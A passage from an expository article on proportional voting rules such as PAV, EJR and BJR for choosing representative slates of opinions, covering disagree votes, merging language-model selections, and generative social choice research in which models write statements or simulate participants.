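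Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because PAV uses only votes, not the meaning of comments. If 30% of participants approve three rewordings of the same opinion, a ten-place slate can fill the three places they are due with those rewordings. Hafid and colleagues address repetition by comparing who approves each comment. They treat two comments as neighbours unless more than 80% of participants vote differently on them. This is a very loose test, because only about half of participants would vote differently on two unrelated comments that each have 50% approval, so those comments would count as neighbours.

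This approach would have trouble even with a stricter threshold. People in the same camp may approve both a comment about privacy and another about cost, so the two would get identical votes although they make different points. Discarding one would take away a place that a large group deserves. It is safer to compare the texts and merge rewordings before voting starts.

The guarantee doesn't cover comments submitted too late for enough participants to vote on them. Halpern and colleagues recommend a submission deadline, which Polis has used before. Voting can begin before the deadline, as long as enough people vote after it.

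### "Disagree" votes

Ordinary PAV treats disagreement as a missing approval. In *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2026) study rules that take disagreement into account. One of the applications they mention is a consultation by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which about 1,000 Americans approved, rejected or abstained on principles for an AI model.

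A common method is to subtract disapprovals from approvals and take the highest totals. Kraiczy and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with 100 voters and ten places:

| | Group 1 (10 candidates) | Group 2 (7 candidates) | Group 3 (10 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters | neutral | approve | approve |
| 40 voters | approve | disapprove | neutral |
| Net approval of each candidate | 40 | 20 | 60 |

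Net approval fills all ten places from group 3, so 40% of the voters get nothing they approve.

In the first model that Kraiczy and colleagues propose, a voter gains as much from keeping a disliked candidate out as from getting a liked one in. PAV extends easily to this model by counting both kinds of success and applying the usual weights. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that this version comes close to giving groups their proportional share of satisfaction on average. They define this share more cautiously than EJR does because other voters may oppose what a group wants.

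For a slate of opinions, though, counting the exclusion of a disliked candidate as a success works poorly. In the example, the extended rule also chooses all ten candidates from group 3. The 40 voters already have seven successes because none of the candidates they dislike is elected. Electing the first candidate they approve would add only 40/8 = 5 points, while the other 60 voters would lose 60/10 = 6. The problem is worse with hundreds of comments, since nearly all of them stay off the slate anyway. A participant who disagrees with 50 comments could start with almost 50 successes, and the first comment they like would then add only about 0.02 points. Kraiczy and colleagues recognise that voters can waste influence on blocking candidates who had no chance of winning, and propose partial remedies.

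The second model treats a group's claim to representation separately from its wish to block candidates. Opponents raise a candidate's price, and supporters must pay the difference. The Method of Equal Shares and Phragmén's method can work this way, but PAV has no natural version of this model.

How to treat "disagree" votes depends on what the slate is for. If it describes what people think, opposition to a view is no reason to leave it out, and ordinary PAV is adequate. In the example, PAV gives six places to the majority and four to the minority. Groups 2 and 3 tie for the majority's six places, so organisers can use the "disagree" votes to break the tie and choose group 3. If the statements will become rules that a model follows, they will also affect the people who oppose them, so Equal Shares with the extra cost is more suitable.

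### Merging a language model's selections

PAV can also combine choices made by a language model instead of by participants. *LaMSUM* (Chhikara, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used it to summarise reports of sexual harassment from five cities, with 545 to 867 posts per city. Each summary was to consist of 50 original posts, but the language models, all from 2024, handled long inputs poorly and tended to favour posts in certain positions. The researchers therefore split the posts into chunks of 100, shuffled each chunk three times and had a model choose 50 posts from each version. A voting rule merged the three selections, and the researchers repeated this with the remaining posts until only 50 were left.

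PAV gave better results than counting votes or adding up points from rankings, as measured by word overlap with summaries that three experts had compiled. Chhikara and colleagues attribute this to PAV's diminishing weights, which they think reduce repetition. This explanation is doubtful because the weights depend on how many of a run's choices have already won. If the same runs chose two reports, PAV treats them the same way whether they describe the same incident or different ones.

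The voters here are three runs of a model. For a chunk of 100 posts, EJR guarantees each run at least 16 of its own choices among the 50 winners, which limits the influence of any one ordering, but it guarantees nothing to the people who wrote the reports. If all three runs leave out a type of harassment, PAV can't add it, however many people reported it.

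## Choosing when a language model writes the statements or simulates the people

So far, every slate has consisted of texts that people wrote themselves. Such a slate can leave out a view that many people share but nobody expressed well. A language model can write the missing statement, but then every statement it could write is a candidate, and organisers can't list them all or collect votes on each one.

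In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues give the model two tasks. A *generative query* requests a statement that suits a given set of participants. A *discriminative query* requests a prediction of how one participant would rate a given statement, based on that person's survey answers or earlier votes. The researchers prove that their procedure yields a representative slate if the model performs both tasks perfectly. Separately, they test how well real models perform the tasks. These tests have to be repeated when a better model comes along, though the proofs remain valid.

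### Why the 2023 version did not use PAV

The first version of the paper, from September 2023, takes JR and EJR from the literature on PAV but doesn't run PAV. Its generative query specifies a set of participants and can't weight some more than others. PAV needs such weights because a new statement adds less to the score for participants who already approve other statements on the slate.

Suppose that ten participants approve nothing on the slate and 14 approve one statement each. A new statement that only the 14 approve adds 7 points to the PAV score, while one that only the ten approve adds 10. A request for the statement with the most supporters among all 24 would return the first, which adds less to the score. An organiser could still have a model write a few hundred statements and run PAV on the predicted votes, but EJR would then hold only with respect to those statements. Fish and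 colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers every statement the model could have written.

For JR, they used Greedy Approval Voting, described earlier, which repeatedly picks the statement with the most supporters among participants who don't yet approve any statement on the slate. Each participant counts fully or not at all, so the query needs no weights.

For EJR, they used the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule, which Brill and Peters had introduced together with EJR+. The rule handles the largest groups first by lowering ℓ from k to 1. At each ℓ, it considers only participants who approve fewer than ℓ statements on the slate and finds the statement with the most approvals from them. If at least ℓ·n/k of them approve that statement, the rule adds it to the slate and searches again at the same ℓ. Otherwise, ℓ falls by one. In the twelve-person example, ℓ = 3 requires six supporters, so the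 bloc of six gets three statements. The bloc of four then gets two at ℓ = 2, and the bloc of two gets one at ℓ = 1, so the split is again 3-2-1.

With a language model, this process produced near-identical statements. This is unsurprising, since the model is asked three times for the statement that best suits a group entitled to three, and its answer hardly changes. GPT-4's vote predictions were also unreliable, with a mean accuracy of 57% to 84%, compared with about 50% for a coin flip on yes-or-no votes. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

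### One statement for each person

Later versions of the paper replace EJR with *balanced justified representation* (BJR). Participants now rate statements on a scale, so the process can distinguish a statement that someone merely accepts from one that captures their view. The fullest version dates from 2025, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) list the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of the ACM*.

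BJR divides the n participants evenly among the k statements on the slate, so each statement stands for about n/k people. A group has a valid complaint if it has at least n/k members, they would all give the same statement at least a certain rating, and each of them rates their own assigned statement below that rating. A slate satisfies BJR if some even division leaves no group with a valid complaint.

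In the twelve-person example, each statement represents two people. The slate 1-1-4 fails because six participants get a statement they don't approve, four of them in the largest bloc. Any two of those four have a valid complaint. The slate 3-2-1 passes because everyone can get a statement from their own bloc.

BJR also rules out some slates that EJR favours. Fish and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, two places and the following ratings:

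| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A and B each express one participant's view precisely, while C and D are bland statements that both participants find acceptable. Each participant's ratings add up to 4 for C and D, against 3 for A and B. EJR, extended to ratings, also rules out choosing A and B, but BJR requires it. Here n/k is 1, so one participant is enough for a complaint, and on any other slate someone has a statement they rate at most 2 when they would rate another 3.

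PAV works with yes-or-no votes, so its choice depends on which ratings count as approval. If a rating of 2 is enough, the pair C and D has a PAV score of 3, and the pair A and B has a score of 2. If only a rating of 3 counts, A and B still score 2, but C and D score 0.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge a case for the other approach. When statements cover different aspects of a view, several of them can represent one person together, and EJR and PAV suit slates of such statements. For example, someone may hold one opinion about an assistant's privacy rules and another about its political neutrality, and a slate with both represents that person better than a slate with only one.

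The question put to participants is a good guide to which case applies. In one of their trials, Fish and colleagues asked how far a statement captured a participant's "full opinion", so one good statement could be enough to represent that participant. Comments on Polis are usually short and make a single point, which favours PAV.

Neither condition implies the other, even with yes-or-no votes. In one example from Fish and colleagues, there are six participants and a slate of four statements. Participants 1, 2 and 3 all approve two statements that are not on the slate, and 1 and 2 also approve one that is. Participants 4, 5 and 6 each approve a different one of the other three statements on the slate. BJR holds because only participant 3 lacks an approved statement, and a violation requires a larger group. EJR fails because participants 1 to 3 are half of the participants and agree on two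 statements, yet none of them approves more than one on the slate.

In their example for the other direction, eight participants are represented by a slate of four statements. Participants 1 to 4 all approve one statement, 5 to 8 all approve another, and every pair of participants has a statement that only those two approve. PAV's highest-scoring slates contain the two popular statements and the statements of two pairs that don't overlap. If one pair comes from each half, everyone can be assigned a statement they approve, and BJR holds. If both pairs come from the first half, the slate has the same PAV score and still satisfies EJR, but two participants in the second half are assigned a statement they don't approve, so BJR fails. An organiser who uses PAV and wants BJR therefore needs to check for it separately.

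### How the process works

With 100 participants and five places, the BJR process runs as follows:

1. Request the statement that makes the 20th-highest rating among the remaining participants as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the 20 participants with the highest predicted ratings for it.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat with the others until the slate has five statements.

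This process satisfies BJR. If a group of at least 20 people would all rate some statement at 4 or higher, they are all still available at the start of the round in which the process first sets one of them aside. The statement chosen in that round must do at least as well as the group's statement, so the person set aside rates it at 4 or higher and the group has no valid complaint.

No model can search every possible statement, so Fish and colleagues approximate the generative query. They sort the remaining participants into clusters with similar views, add a few smaller groups of five or ten like-minded people, and have GPT-4o write a statement for each group. They then use the discriminative query to predict everyone's ratings and choose the best statement. Writing several candidates improved the results in a test on random groups of four participants, where each statement was scored by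 its lowest predicted rating in the group. One generated statement beat all four participants' own statements 61% of the time, and the best of four generated statements did so 79% of the time. Because the test also relied on predicted ratings, it can't reveal errors that affect both the choice and the evaluation.

In a large consultation, a prompt may not have room for every participant's answers. If each query could cover only 16 of the 100 participants, no process could guarantee even JR. Suppose one statement would please everyone, but each set of 16 also has a statement that pleases only them. The model could then answer every query correctly without producing the universal statement. Five of the narrow statements please at most 80 people, and the remaining 20 are a large enough group to deserve a statement.

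Real opinions are unlikely to be so fragmented. Fish and colleagues prove that queries about random samples are enough to reach BJR with high probability if opinions have some structure. For example, opinions might vary along three dimensions, with people preferring statements close to their own position. The necessary sample size grows roughly as k⁴ but doesn't depend on the number of participants, so in principle the process could serve a whole country.

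### The abortion trial

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered questions in their own words and rated five example statements. The process generated five statements from these answers. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

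A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", the top two of seven levels. Only one person chose a level below "well", the midpoint.

The model and the topic may account for much of these good results. As a comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers in a single prompt and had it write five statements. That slate got 78 ratings in the top two levels, only six fewer than the original slate. The assignment also used the new participants' own ratings, which inflates both slates' results.

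The researchers also used each slate's statements to look for BJR violations in the other. The largest group with a common complaint had five members for the BJR slate and nine for the single-prompt slate. A violation requires 20 members, so neither slate failed. But the test covered only ten statements, and some unwritten statement might have revealed a larger group.

An earlier trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users gave similar results. Of 100 people in a new sample, 93 felt that one of the five statements captured their view "mostly" or "perfectly". That trial did not require people to be spread evenly over the statements, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 84 in the abortion trial.

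A model may serve some groups worse than others. Chooi and colleagues had GPT write single statements of common ground for simulated voters. They scored each statement by how strong a case some group of voters had for vetoing it, with 0 meaning no case. When the voters were all conservative and the topic was abortion, statements GPT wrote from the topic alone scored 0.28 on average, worse than existing statements picked at random (0.18). Giving GPT descriptions of the voters lowered the score to 0.11, but a veto-based voting rule that chose among existing statements reached 0.001. On the other five topics, the descriptions brought GPT's average below 0.01. This matters for the BJR process because the model writes for like-minded groups, some of which will hold views that it expresses poorly.

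For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest checking the generated slate with real votes instead of predictions. Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote, and organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR violation.

### Length limits and imperfect predictions

A slate of five statements can be a few lines long or several pages. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title as the first paper, therefore limit the total number of words. With 80 participants and 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a group of 20 is entitled to a statement of 40 words. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, the majority's opinion should fill 90% of the text, because two statements of equal length would mislead readers about how common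 each view is.

The process starts at the highest rating level and requests statements of increasing length, each written to gain as many supporters as possible at that level. If a statement has enough predicted supporters for its length, the process adds it to the slate and sets aside the number of those supporters that its length requires. When no remaining statement has enough supporters, the process lowers the rating level and starts again.

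Boehmer and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for when the model makes mistakes. Suppose predicted ratings are never off by more than one level, and each generated statement has at least 80% of the supporters that the best possible one would have. A group must then be 1.25 times the usual size to be covered, and at least one member gets a statement they rate no more than two levels below the rating that the whole group would give an alternative. No algorithm can avoid the two-level loss in general.

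Two levels is a lot on a six-level scale. The assumption is also hard to check because the error limit has to hold for every participant and every statement, so good average accuracy isn't enough to confirm it.

Boehmer and colleagues tested a GPT-4o implementation of their process on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They sampled alternative statements and counted how many revealed a violation of their word-based version of BJR. Between 5% and 19% did so for their process, which therefore fell short of proportionality, compared with 13% to 68% for four simpler methods, which did worse on every dataset. A separate GPT-4o prompt supplied the ratings for this evaluation, and none of the people who wrote the texts rated the slates.

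### Choosing which people to simulate

A model can also simulate people while it answers a user's question. In *simulation-augmented generation*, a 2026 proposal, a chatbot answers a contentious question by querying simulations of individual people and combining their answers into one response. Querying a thousand simulations for every question would be slow and expensive, so the system has to pick about ten that represent the rest.

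*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice with an expanding-approvals rule instead of PAV. The rule uses degrees of preference and needs no fixed cut-off for approval. As in the Method of Equal Shares, people buy answers from equal budgets. At first, people approve only answers they value very highly. The rule gradually lowers this threshold, and as soon as an answer's supporters can jointly afford it, they pay for it and it joins the slate. The rule stops when the slate has k answers.

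The guarantee resembles EJR+. Suppose a slate of ten answers is meant to represent 1,000 people, and 300 of them all value some unselected answer at or above a certain level. The slate must then contain at least three answers that are each valued that highly by someone in the group. EJR+ would require a single person in the group to approve all three, but here it can be a different person for each answer.

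The simulated people can be a random sample of a much larger population, but the guarantee is then looser. For eight billion people and ten answers, the formula gives about 9,000 simulations if a group must make up 14% of the population, instead of 10%, to be guaranteed one answer. The looser guarantee also allows the answers to match the group's preferences less closely.

To avoid generating thousands of answers per question, Kraiczy and colleagues train a model that uses less compute to predict roughly what view each simulated person would express. The rule selects ten people based on these predictions, and only their simulations are used to generate answers. The guarantee weakens as the predictions become less accurate and as the simulations diverge from the people they stand for.

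Kraiczy and colleagues tested this on political questions from Remesh and on personal dilemmas from Reddit. For every slate size from three to ten, their method met the proportionality condition on more questions than choosing people at random or with k-means, a standard clustering method. But its success rate fell as the slates grew. They suspect that prediction errors cause more failures on larger slates because smaller groups are then entitled to representation. The same rule always met the condition when it was given the answers of all the simulations, so better predictions should help.

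The tests compared the selected answers with those of the other simulations, not with the views of the people the simulations imitate. A system could score perfectly and still misrepresent the public if its simulations were biased in the same direction.

Other 2026 proposals use justified representation to choose juries of *reward models*, which score a chatbot's possible answers, or to choose which sides of an issue an answer should present. These proposals also use axioms associated with PAV, but with other selection rules.
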